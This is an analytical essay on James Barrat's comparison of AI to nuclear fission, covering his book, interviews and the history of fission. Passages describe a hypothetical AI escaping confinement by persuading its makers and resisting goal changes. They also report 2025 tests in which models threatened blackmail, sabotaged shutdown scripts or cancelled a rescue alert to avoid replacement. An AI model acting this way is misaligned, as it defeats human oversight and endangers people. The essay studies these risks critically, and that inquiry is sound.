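# James Barrat's comparison of AI to nuclear fission

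## The 2013 passage and the book's argument

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* is a book about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which Thomas Dunne Books published in October 2013. Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker, and he wrote it for general readers. He ends the first chapter with five sentences that compare AI to nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that drives both power stations and atomic bombs. AI, he writes, is "a dual-use technology like nuclear fission", and fission "can illuminate cities or incinerate them". (The printed verb is "illuminate"; "light cities or incinerate them" is a paraphrase.) He makes four claims there:

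1. AI resembles fission in that people can put it to very good or very bad uses.
2. Before 1945 most people could not imagine the power of fission.
3. Advanced AI in 2013 stood where fission stood in the 1930s.
4. Humanity would probably not survive if advanced AI arrived as abruptly as fission did.

The first claim is true of many technologies, including explosives and aircraft. The fourth contains the warning, and supporting it also requires arguing that advanced AI could arrive abruptly and that people could not control it once it had. Barrat's forecast assumes that people fail to prepare. Earlier in the chapter, he calls extinction likely "if we do not begin preparing very, very carefully now".

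### The terms of the comparison

A dual-use technology is one that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often civilian and military ones. Fission is a clear case because the same reaction serves both. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction.

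Whether a chain reaction runs a power station or destroys a city depends largely on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split. Reactor operators keep the power output level by holding *k* at 1 with rods that absorb surplus neutrons. Bomb designers push *k* well above 1. If *k* is 2, the number of splits doubles with each generation, and a generation lasts about a hundredth of a microsecond. After 80 generations, in less than a microsecond, roughly half a kilogram of uranium has split.

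In Barrat's comparison, "advanced AI" covers two things that did not exist in 2013. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. AI at the time was narrow, meaning that a program that played chess well could do little else.

Barrat, born in 1960, came to AI from filmmaking. Macmillan Speakers, the agency that books his talks, lists *The Gospel of Judas* and *Herod's Lost Tomb* among his best-known films. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he dates his interest in AI to 2000, when he was working on a TLC programme about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew. For the programme he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to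 bring long life and enhanced minds, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who insisted that robots would be allies. He also interviewed Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel and was more pessimistic. According to Barrat's account in *OUR FINAL INVENTION* (2016), a text posted on a blog, Clarke told him, "I think it's just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind."

Barrat's recollections of Clarke's reasoning vary a little. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he credits Clarke with the idea that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, and that smarter machines would steer it instead. He had earlier described the same idea to Smithsonian magazine as his own realisation, without mentioning Clarke. The idea led him to interview AI researchers about what could go wrong. He turned the material into a book because he thought a good discussion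 of AI held too much information for a film.

### Why Barrat expected an abrupt arrival

The argument for abruptness comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes in the Second World War. Barrat tells Good's story in a chapter that the website io9 published as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first such machine as the last invention that people need ever make.

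Barrat took his title from that line, and he points out that people who quote it usually omit Good's closing proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got it from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. The reviewer in New Statesman (2023), who found the book prescient, treated Good's change of mind as central to it.

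Good's change of mind reflects how he weighed the danger, but it doesn't strengthen the case that an explosion would happen. Barrat is too generous in calling the 1965 argument a proof, because it rests on an unstated assumption that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find. If better designs get harder to find faster than the designers get better, progress slows and there is no explosion.

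Barrat makes the same assumption in his own example and puts numbers on it. He opens the book with the "Busy Child", an imaginary program on a supercomputer that runs, by his estimate, at about twice the speed of a human brain. The program rewrites its own code. Each rewrite takes a few minutes and raises its intelligence by 3 percent, and the gains compound. It passes human level and in two days is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

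These figures are consistent with one another. After *n* rewrites the program's ability is 1.03ⁿ times its starting level, so it doubles in about 23 rewrites and grows a thousandfold in about 234. If the two days (2,880 minutes) are counted from human level, each rewrite can take about 12 minutes, and ability doubles roughly every five hours.

The thousandfold increase depends on the gain staying at 3 percent per rewrite. If each percentage gain is instead 1 percent smaller than the one before, so that the second rewrite adds 2.97 percent and the third 2.94, the program's ability levels off at about twenty times its starting point, however long it runs. If each rewrite adds a fixed amount equal to 3 percent of the *original* ability, 234 rewrites give a factor of eight. The growth of the Busy Child has the same mathematical form as the chain reaction in a bomb, with 1.03 in place of *k*,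 but physicists could measure *k*, whereas Barrat made up the 3 percent. It is also unclear what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean, since IQ tests, which he has the program take, rank people against each other and have no zero point from which to multiply.

By late 2026 there was evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) discusses the figures in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing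 power did not explain it. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

In October 2026, the month of its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the phrase as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. People could still be directing that work, even though the phrase sounds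 like the Busy Child.

Good's premise that machines can help design better machines has held up well, but Barrat's timetable has not come close to being met. A doubled pace of improvement at a company full of researchers is far short of a program that doubles its own ability every five hours without help. Superintelligence also need not come from recursive self-improvement. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists it as one of four routes, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and better coordination between AI agents.

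### Why Barrat expected people to lose control

An abrupt arrival would be harmless if the new machine did what its makers wanted. Barrat doubts that it would, mainly because of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a capable system the same few subgoals, which he called basic AI drives. The Science News review of *Our Final Invention* lists them as efficiency, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. A machine cannot reach any goal once it is switched off, so one that plans well will plan to avoid shutdown. It will also plan to get more energy, money and computing power, because these help with nearly any goal. Barrat extends the logic to repairs. If the makers try to correct a fault in the machine's goal, it has reason to resist, because the change would prevent it from achieving the goal it has now.

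None of this requires the program to have feelings, although Barrat sometimes writes as if it did (his captive program "wants its freedom"). In the story, the makers of the Busy Child have disconnected it from every network, and it must persuade one of them to reconnect it. Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner might offer them cheese, very long lives or, better, protection from whatever the cats are building, since the mice cannot rule out that the cats are close behind. The prisoner can escape if the guards give in even once.

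Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, criticized the theory of drives in an October 2013 New Yorker essay, which the Oxford Martin School reposted. He thought it glib of Barrat to presume that any sufficiently complex, goal-driven system would try to preserve itself and gather resources. He noted that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, had never tried to gather resources. But Marcus then conceded much of Barrat's point, writing that goals could change as machines got smarter and that nobody could simply dismiss the risk once computers could reprogram themselves.

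Deep Blue is a weak counterexample because it represented nothing beyond the chessboard, and a system that cannot represent its own power supply cannot plan to protect it. Newer models can represent such things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and at Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested leading models in situations where someone was about to replace them or shut them down, and some of the models threatened blackmail or sabotaged the shutdown script. The settings were artificial, and in the blackmail tests the researchers invented the company and its emails and deliberately closed off the milder options. Models have now shown the behaviour that Marcus could not find in 2013 in at least some tests, but the tests don't establish whether it comes from Omohundro's logic or from patterns in the human writing on which the models trained. They are also weak evidence of how often it would occur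 in ordinary use.

Barrat does not think the danger depends on malice. "Superintelligent AI won't have to hate us to destroy us," he writes. He thinks it is a mistake to expect a superintelligent machine to hate people, and just as much a mistake to expect it to be fond of them, since nothing in its origins would have rewarded empathy. He compares it to farmers, who plough up the nests of field mice without hating them.

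He illustrates the point with tiny machines that copy themselves and convert all the matter they reach into something the AI can use, killing everyone as a side effect. He says that at a minute and a half per copy, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. But reaching that number requires 36 doublings, or 54 minutes at that speed; ten hours fits a copying time of about 1,000 seconds. The error matters little, because the scenario depends on whether anyone could build such machines at all, and Barrat takes that for granted.

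Barrat uses the best-known rules for machines, the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, to argue that rules may not be enough to make a machine safe. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human or allow harm through inaction, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In the story "Runaround", engineers order a robot to fetch a substance that is dangerous to it. Caught between obeying the order and protecting itself, the robot walks in circles until the engineers risk their lives to break the deadlock. Barrat adds that the laws' key words are vague. A robot must know a great deal about the world to apply "injure", so a person could trick it into poisoning someone by asking it to mix an ingredient it does not recognise as toxic.

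As Barrat admits, Asimov needed his laws to fail because the failures gave him his plots. The stories can show that short rules conflict and don't cover every situation, but not that every method of instilling values will fail. Barrat made a better argument for that claim when he told Smithsonian magazine that people disagree about morals across cultures and over time, and so have no agreed morals to program in.

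After Asimov the chapter turns to weapons. Barrat says that semi-autonomous drones already kill dozens of people a year and that 56 countries have battlefield robots or are developing them, and the fission passage follows directly. This placement explains the phrase "dual-use", because Barrat has just been writing about misuse, in which people direct an AI system to harmful ends. Most of the chapter is about loss of control, in which the system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Fission is a natural comparison for misuse because somebody decides whether to build the reactor or the bomb, but nobody can make that kind of decision once the Busy Child has escaped. Barrat did mean to cover both dangers. He told Smithsonian magazine that his book's new argument was that people would also misuse AI on the way to human-level intelligence, and he kept using the fission comparison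 in interviews for years afterwards.

### What other reviewers made of it

Seth Baum, who ran a research institute on global catastrophes, reviewed *Our Final Invention* warmly in *Scientific American*. He disclosed that he knew Barrat personally, that Barrat had sent him a free advance copy in the hope of a review, that the book cited his research, and that he advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that features heavily in it. He welcomed the book as a counterweight to Kurzweil's optimism. Barrat was convinced that trouble lay ahead, but Baum was "not so sure". He noted that most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, but he still thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance deserved serious attention.

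Baum's main complaint was that Barrat spent only about half a chapter on remedies. The complaint is fair, because Barrat's forecast depends on whether people prepare. Barrat said more about remedies in his Smithsonian interview, where he called for AI developers to hold a meeting like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, where geneticists who had paused their research agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. He also mentioned Omohundro's proposal to use provably safe AI systems to help build the next, more capable ones.

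In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Allison Berke reviewed the book for a US Air Force journal alongside one by Kurzweil and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She faulted all three for neglecting analogies with earlier technologies whose feared consequences had not come about. Nuclear weapons were one of her two examples, and she wrote that deliberate cooperation, technological limitations and safeguards had averted the predicted catastrophe. Barrat did draw a nuclear analogy, but he used it to warn about an abrupt introduction of AI, and the passage leaves out the decades after 1945, when the catastrophe Berke had in mind did not happen.

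## How Barrat repeated and changed the comparison, 2013 to 2026

*Our Final Invention* also compares the race to build superintelligence to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Barrat credits the comparison to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In the passage, quoted in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat says that in both cases people work in secret on technologies that could cause a catastrophe, but that the AI race has no "commonsense brakes". He says that nobody knows who is ahead, so everyone assumes that somebody else is, and that whoever wins will be the first to confront the Busy Child.

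Mutual assured destruction deterred a first strike because each government knew that enough of the other side's missiles would survive to destroy it in return. In the AI race Barrat describes, taking the next step in research brings no such penalty, and rivals may not even know that someone has taken it.

But if the competitors in this passage believed Barrat, they would expect the winner to perish with everyone else, and nobody would want to win. The race makes sense only if the competitors think they can control what they build, or fear a rival's machine more than their own. Vinge took the second view in a 1993 essay that Barrat quotes. He argued that progress would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, because a country that banned the work would only leave it to someone else. This is plausible, because the Cold War powers were restrained by fear of one unmistakable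 act, the launch of an attack, and AI research has no obvious equivalent.

### Interviews and articles, 2013 to 2015

Barrat used weapons comparisons in interviews from the start. In Danaylov's podcast episode *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (1 October 2013), he explained why he saw AI as more like ballistic missiles than video games.

When Smithsonian magazine asked Barrat what evidence he had for his idea, he replied that advanced AI was a dual-use technology like fission, and that people were "just starting to see the harm". As examples, he said that the US National Security Agency had used data-mining tools to search phone and email records on a huge scale, and that the Department of Defense was paying companies to develop drones and robots that could kill without a human decision.

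These examples do not support the idea the magazine had asked about, that machines would surpass people and take control. The NSA case shows that an agency with powerful software may abuse it. Barrat relied on the experts in his book for the claim that machines would take over. The comparison with fission isn't evidence for either claim, since what people did with one technology cannot establish what another will do.

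Autonomous weapons are harder to classify. A commander who sends a robot to kill civilians is misusing it, but if the robot mistakes a farmer for a soldier, nobody intended the death. Barrat rightly asked whether the makers, the users or no one would be to blame in such a case. He also told the magazine that these weapons would eventually turn against humanity, but he did not explain how misidentifying targets would lead to a weapon fighting its owners.

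Barrat extended the comparison into a sequence of events in an article for the website io9, *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?* The article probably dates from around January 2015, because Barrat places warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about a month earlier, and Hawking gave his best-known warning to the BBC in December 2014. In Barrat's account, people first promoted fission as a source of free energy, then used it to destroy two cities, then spent some seventy years under the threat of mutual destruction. He writes that AI is "roughly tracking fission's development".

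In the book, Barrat compared advanced AI to fission in the 1930s. In the io9 article, he calls AI "already weaponized", referring to tools that damage privacy and civil rights. The article therefore applies the comparison to existing software instead of machines that had not yet been built. This makes the comparison easier to support with examples, but they concern surveillance, whereas the book warned of extinction.

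Barrat also argues that AI's future is more dangerous than fission's, partly because people can create AI with tools no costlier or more conspicuous than laptops, a point he takes from Musk. This has not been true of the most capable systems, which companies train in enormous data centres. By 2026 Barrat himself cited the size of those data centres as a sign of how many resources AI consumes. His claim is more accurate about copying AI than about creating it. Unlike a reactor, a trained model can be sent over the internet. Anyone who obtains its files can duplicate them, and small models run on laptops.

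In the article, Barrat also draws two other contrasts between AI and other technologies, both of which he would repeat for years. He says people can more or less contain the damage after a fire or a bomb, whereas code spreads around the world at once and nobody can find every copy. He adds that intelligent systems "won't want to be found". He also says that intelligence creates new technologies, which a loom cannot do.

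He offers these contrasts as an answer to Ray Kurzweil, who had written that technology had always been a double-edged sword, since fire kept people warm and also burned down their villages. Barrat calls this a "sop", but it has the same structure as his own sentence about illuminating and incinerating cities. He had also made the same point in a December 2013 KCRW radio interview about *Our Final Invention*, where he said that every technology since fire had brought both promise and peril.

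Later in 2015, Barrat gave his most careful account of what "dual use" means in an article for HuffPost. He again used fission as his example, and added that dual-use technologies are "only as harmful as their users' intentions". He connected this to Hawking's 2014 distinction between the short-term effect of AI, which depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect, which depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

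Barrat uses the fission comparison only when he discusses the short term, to introduce his passages on battlefield robots and the NSA. For the long term, he relies instead on Good's intelligence explosion and Omohundro's basic AI drives. His argument is sound because he uses the comparison to support only his claims about misuse.

### From 2017 to 2026

In March 2017, Barrat again made fission central to his larger warning when Mountain Beltway asked him how AI ranked against threats such as nuclear war and climate change. He said that AI was coming faster than any of them and could do more damage, and that the situation was "analogous to the birth of nuclear fission". He described AI as being in its "honeymoon phase", with useful products arriving all the time while laboratories worked on autonomous weapons and intelligent malware. He said AI was "more sensitive" than fission and needed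 more care because it was "the technology that invents technology", which restates the contrast with the loom.

In the interview, Barrat added that the world would have been better off if people had not developed fission in secret, and he worried that companies were developing AI behind closed doors. He reasoned that an informed public would force businesses to consider safety as well as profit. This is hard to reconcile with the fear he expressed in 2015. If dangerous AI needs only cheap tools, publishing the methods helps the people he worries about as well as informing the public. Openness about risks and test results would avoid most of that problem, but he did not distinguish it from openness about how to build the systems.

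The comparison is much less prominent after that. Barrat wrote a new preface when Quercus published *Our Final Invention* in Britain in 2023. According to The Bookseller's *Quercus buys Barat's book on AI* (2023), the preface opens with neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google. The announcement does not mention fission.

Barrat's next book, *The intelligence explosion*, came out in September 2025. Some of its chapter titles refer to explosives, such as "lighting the fuse" and "countdown", but a fuse suggests dynamite as readily as a nuclear bomb. Barrat's five-point summary of the book, *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, makes no nuclear comparison. If the book does, he did not think it important enough to summarise. He also distinguished between dangers that are often grouped together as "dual-use". A superintelligence told to eliminate cancer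 might do so by eliminating people, while authoritarian regimes and extremists might use AI for surveillance, propaganda or cyberattacks.

The phrase "light cities" does not appear in any interview that exists in writing. Barrat may have used it in a recording without a transcript, such as *109. Intelligence explosion with James Barrat*, his hour-long conversation with Ben Byford in March 2026.

Barrat compared AI to nuclear weapons again in May 2026, when he spoke to WXXI, a public broadcaster in Rochester, New York, for *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026). He said the problem of AI would be permanent: "AI, once it goes off, you cannot clean it up." An atom bomb is tragic, he said, but people can mostly clean up after it within a few generations, once the radiation has faded.

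The contrast is less clear than he suggests, because he compares a single bomb with the worst possible outcome of AI. A large nuclear war would be a fairer comparison, and he had written in the first chapter of *Our Final Invention* that nuclear weapons gave people the ability to kill most of the world's inhabitants. The contrast depends on the difference he described in 2015, that a bomb does nothing after it explodes, whereas a system with goals could keep acting and evade attempts to stop it.

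By 2026 he could also cite experiments, which are better evidence than an analogy. He told WXXI that AI systems had shown Omohundro's drives in experiments, including one in which an AI arranged for its maker to be put somewhere without oxygen because he planned to unplug it. He seems to be describing one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, but he overstates what happened. In the researchers' scenario, a fictional executive was already trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and some models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. The test is still more relevant to loss of control than anything the NSA did with phone records.

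In the interview, he said that if he were king, he would unplug AI until people understood it. He also called for "a Los Alamos project" for safe AI, after the laboratory in New Mexico where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs. He presumably meant the concentration of money and talent there, since Los Alamos was also the centre of the secret work he had regretted in 2017. He hoped that fear would lead the United States and China to cooperate, a change from the book's parallel with MAD, in which nothing was going to slow the competitors down.

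Asked how his first book looked after thirteen years, Barrat said that what he "got really wrong" was not expecting private companies to create AGI first, though he added that nobody had created it yet. He had expected the NSA or another part of government to get there first because of its money, and he recalled that the NSA had a secret budget of $50 billion. That figure is close to the 2013 budget for all US intelligence agencies, of which the NSA received about a fifth.

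Barrat was less wrong than he suggested. He had identified the right competitors, though he misjudged which of them would lead. In 2013 he told Smithsonian magazine that AGI was "job number one" for Google, IBM, several smaller companies, the NSA and the Pentagon's research agency, and that profit was the main motive. By 2017 he was saying that the best programmers had left the military for companies.

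The mistake is relevant to the comparison, because someone reasoning from the history of the bomb would have expected a government to lead and looked for the danger in a secret state laboratory, as Barrat did. The US government paid for the first bombs, ran the programme and decided how to use them. But AI companies sell their systems to the public and answer to investors, and governments have to regulate them from outside.

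### Misuse and loss of control

Calling a technology dual-use means that its effects depend on how people choose to use it. They can use image recognition, for example, to find tumours or to select targets. The term fits Barrat's warnings about surveillance and autonomous weapons well. It also implies a remedy, restricting who can have the technology and what they may do with it.

The HuffPost definition, under which harm depends on users' intentions, does not fit Barrat's main warning. If only kind and responsible people ever owned advanced AI, there would be no misuse and, by that definition, no harm. But the danger in the story of the Busy Child does not come from its makers, who already mean well, so better owners would not remove it.

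Barrat comes close to saying this himself. In the io9 article, he calls the argument that the problem is the people who control AI, not AI itself, "half-true". His contrasts between AI and fission concede the rest of the point, since uranium does not avoid discovery and a reactor does not design a better reactor. In his account, superintelligence is frightening because it could do both, so the comparison fails where he most needs it. The chapter that ends with fission also contains a warning against this kind of comparison. A few paragraphs before the fission passage, Barrat quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom saying that superintelligence is "not just another technology, another tool".

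A reactor accident is a closer parallel to loss of control. Nobody chose a harmful use of fission at Chernobyl in 1986; the operators were carrying out a safety test when the chain reaction went out of control and the reactor exploded. Barrat names Chernobyl in the title of his io9 article, and in 2026 he cited Charles Perrow's work on the Three Mile Island reactor accident for the idea that complex systems inevitably have accidents. Comparing AI to a reactor that its operators could not control would have suited his argument better than comparing it to a choice between reactors and bombs.

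Even so, a runaway reactor has no goal and does not anticipate what its operators will do next. Engineers could also study Chernobyl afterwards and change other reactors, and Barrat thinks people may not get that chance with AI. He quoted the ethicist Wendell Wallach's remark that automation needs "a chastening accident", one bad enough to change people's behaviour but mild enough to recover from, and said that accidents with AI tend instead to be "terminal". That is true of an escaped superintelligence, but people can study the failures of the weaker systems that come before it, and Barrat relied on such failures himself when he cited the experiments.

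Barrat could reply that this reads too much into the comparison, and that he meant only that people develop powerful technologies faster than they learn to handle them. His own words support this reading well. In the io9 article he writes that "innovation races far ahead of stewardship", and his examples include the pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people. In 2017 he predicted that the money at stake would ensure that companies developed AI with "haste, not stewardship". The book's warning about an abrupt introduction is also about a lack of preparation. If that is what he meant, it makes no difference whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a careless operator or the machine itself, because an unprepared society is exposed to all of them.

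Dual use still matters to the argument because it explains the haste. People would easily abandon a technology that only did harm. They pursue AI because it may cure diseases and make fortunes, and competitors who want those benefits have a reason to hurry past the safety work.

This is the best defence of the comparison, but it means the comparison shows less. Fission becomes one example of haste among several, and Bhopal would serve nearly as well. The example gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would resist control, so Barrat still needs Omohundro's argument for that. The defence also depends on whether people in the 1930s and 1940s developed fission faster than they thought through its dangers.

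## Whether the history of fission fits the comparison

Scientists discussed the dangers of atomic energy more than thirty years before anyone discovered fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the public warnings to the British chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might lack only a detonator. Barrat, however, said in the io9 article and again to Mountain Beltway that people in the 1920s and 1930s saw fission as a source of free energy and only afterwards made it into a weapon.

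People in the 1920s discussed atomic energy in general, not fission, which nobody knew of until December 1938. They knew that radium atoms had to contain a large store of energy because radium kept itself slightly warmer than its surroundings, but they had no way of releasing that energy on demand.

If "fission" is a slip for "atomic energy", Barrat is right that it had enthusiasts, but people voiced fears about it at the same time. The British scientist Francis Aston said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. In the same speech he considered whether the process might detonate all the water on earth, though he thought this too unlikely to worry about. That year the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky asked whether people knew how to direct atomic energy "to good and not to self-destruction".

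H. G. Wells wrote something close to Barrat's sentence about cities a century earlier, in *The World Set Free* (1914). A character in the novel imagines a source of power small enough to hold, with enough energy "to light a city for a year, fight a fleet of battleships". According to Big Think, Wells dedicated the book to Soddy's work on radium and coined the term "atomic bombs" in it, although his bombs burn continuously instead of exploding all at once.

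### Which part of the 1930s

Barrat wrote in 2013 that with advanced AI "we're in the 1930s right now". Early in that decade, the leading experts doubted that atomic energy would ever be useful. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the foremost nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who thought it would be was "talking moonshine". Writers often shorten the remark, as UnHerd does, so that it seems to rule out useful atomic energy permanently. In the version Badash and colleagues give, Rutherford limited it to the means and knowledge then available.

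On those terms he was right. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts, the unit of energy used for single particles. But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters would put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out.

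A chain reaction avoids this problem because each split supplies the particles for the next. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London and read Wells, thought of the idea after Rutherford's speech. UnHerd dates it to the following day. Badash and colleagues give no exact date but place it after a visit to Rutherford. Szilard told a friend that on this visit he was "thrown out of Rutherford's office" for proposing a version that used protons. He later recalled, in an account quoted by Atomic Archive, that he needed an element that would emit two neutrons when it absorbed one.

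Szilard did not know which element that was. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. His first candidate, beryllium, was wrong, and indium failed too. In December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy.

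Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had already split uranium in 1934 without realising it. Fermi thought he had made elements heavier than uranium. *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Holden, 1989) notes that someone almost immediately published a paper suggesting the right explanation, but neither its author nor anyone else took it seriously.

Until 1938, physicists knew that atoms contained energy but not how to release it. The physicist Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more they learned. In 1939 they had a mechanism, fission, that they could measure. Advanced AI in 2013 was more like nuclear energy before the discovery of fission, since researchers could argue that it was possible but had no agreed method of building it.

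That parallel is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, but not to believe any particular forecast, because enthusiasts for atomic energy were often wrong too. In 1903, for example, newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, but no such car ever appeared.

### What people knew before Hiroshima

Newspapers reported fission within weeks of its discovery, although a 2013 review of *Our Final Invention* on the website SingularityHub said that the world first learned of it at Hiroshima. Niels Bohr announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, and the city's Evening Star put it on the front page two days later. The Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez read about it during a haircut and left before the barber had finished. On 11 February, Nature published *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, in which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch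 explained that the neutron makes the nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid until it breaks.

The press soon took up the idea of a bomb. In May 1939 a New York Times reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide, a wild exaggeration. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic weapons were conceivable.

Barrat's own claim, that the power of fission was "unimaginable to most people before 1945", is more careful. It is defensible for the general public, but wrong about physicists and the children who read science fiction magazines. According to Literary Hub's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, atomic bombs had appeared regularly in popular entertainment for three decades, yet the news of 1945 was still a revelation to most people. Wartime censorship probably contributed. In June 1943 the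 US Office of Censorship told thousands of publications and radio stations not to mention atom smashing, fission or uranium.

In 2017 Barrat also regretted that people had developed fission in secret. The bomb was developed in secret, but the early research was public. In February 1939 Szilard proposed that physicists stop publishing, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In March, after experiments showed that fission released neutrons, Fermi agreed to delay some papers, but the agreement collapsed when a group in Paris published its own results. Self-censorship did not work in the United States until mid-1940.

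The Paris paper of 22 April is awkward for Barrat's belief in openness. It reported 3.5 neutrons per fission (the correct figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look likely. Within a week, the British government was trying to obtain Belgian uranium, and participants at a meeting in Germany had decided to secure all the uranium in the country.

The later secrecy did not work well either. Hiding the project's existence achieved little. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* recounts that physicists abroad noticed their American colleagues had stopped publishing and guessed why. Soviet spies also obtained technical details that, by one historian's estimate, saved their country about two years, so keeping the designs secret would have delayed the Soviet bomb.

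### Whether anyone prepared

The events of 1939 largely support the idea that people developed fission faster than they learned to handle it. American physicists met in Washington that April and argued about how large an area a bomb might destroy. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone raising a moral objection. Most of those involved thought a weapon was a long way off, perhaps a task for the next generation. The historians did collect cases of people refusing to work on a weapon, but none dates from 1939 and most date from 1942 or later.

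Some people saw the problem and concluded they could do nothing about it. C. P. Snow, the novelist who edited the British magazine Discovery, wrote in 1939 that people could not be trusted with an atomic weapon. He still saw "no ethical problem" in making it, because every large laboratory would get the same results and America had to build it before Germany did. Vinge made much the same argument about AI in 1993.

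Barrat hopes that an informed public will make companies careful, but the history of fission is less encouraging. Four decades of warnings about atomic energy had produced almost no preparation by the time fission arrived.

### How abrupt it was

Hahn and Strassmann made their discovery in December 1938, less than seven years before the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews calls this "an astonishing pace of scientific progress" in Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023).

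For more than a year after the discovery of fission, experts disagreed about whether a bomb was practical. Szilard thought one would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane. Bohr said in April 1939 that making one would take "the entire efforts of a country", because uranium-235 is only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Opinion changed in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, whereas earlier estimates had run to tons of uranium.

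Bohr's remark was an exaggeration, but he was right that the work would be enormous. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, almost 1 percent of the country's annual output. According to Windows on Theory, much of the expense came from haste. When the project's leaders had several methods to choose from, they pursued all of them at once in case some failed. They borrowed 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury when copper ran short.

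Fission arrived abruptly because a government at war paid to develop it quickly. In Barrat's intelligence explosion, the speed comes from the machine improving itself, whether or not anyone wants faster progress. The bomb shows how fast people can develop a dangerous technology when they fear a rival, so it is evidence for an arms race in AI, but not for a machine that improves itself beyond its makers' control.

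### Whether people can clean up after a bomb

Barrat also gets the timing of Chernobyl wrong. He wrote in the io9 article that victims were still dying of radiation poisoning forty years after the disaster, but the reactor had exploded less than thirty years earlier, in April 1986. Radiation poisoning is the wrong term too, because it killed 28 plant workers and firefighters within months, while the danger to people exposed to lower doses is developing cancer years later.

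Barrat told WXXI in 2026 that people can mostly clean up after an atom bomb within a few generations, but Hiroshima recovered faster than that. The bomb exploded about 600 metres above the ground, so relatively little radioactive material settled on the city. Some trams were running again within three days, and by the mid-1950s the population was back to about its pre-war level. But roughly 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945, and some survivors later developed cancer.

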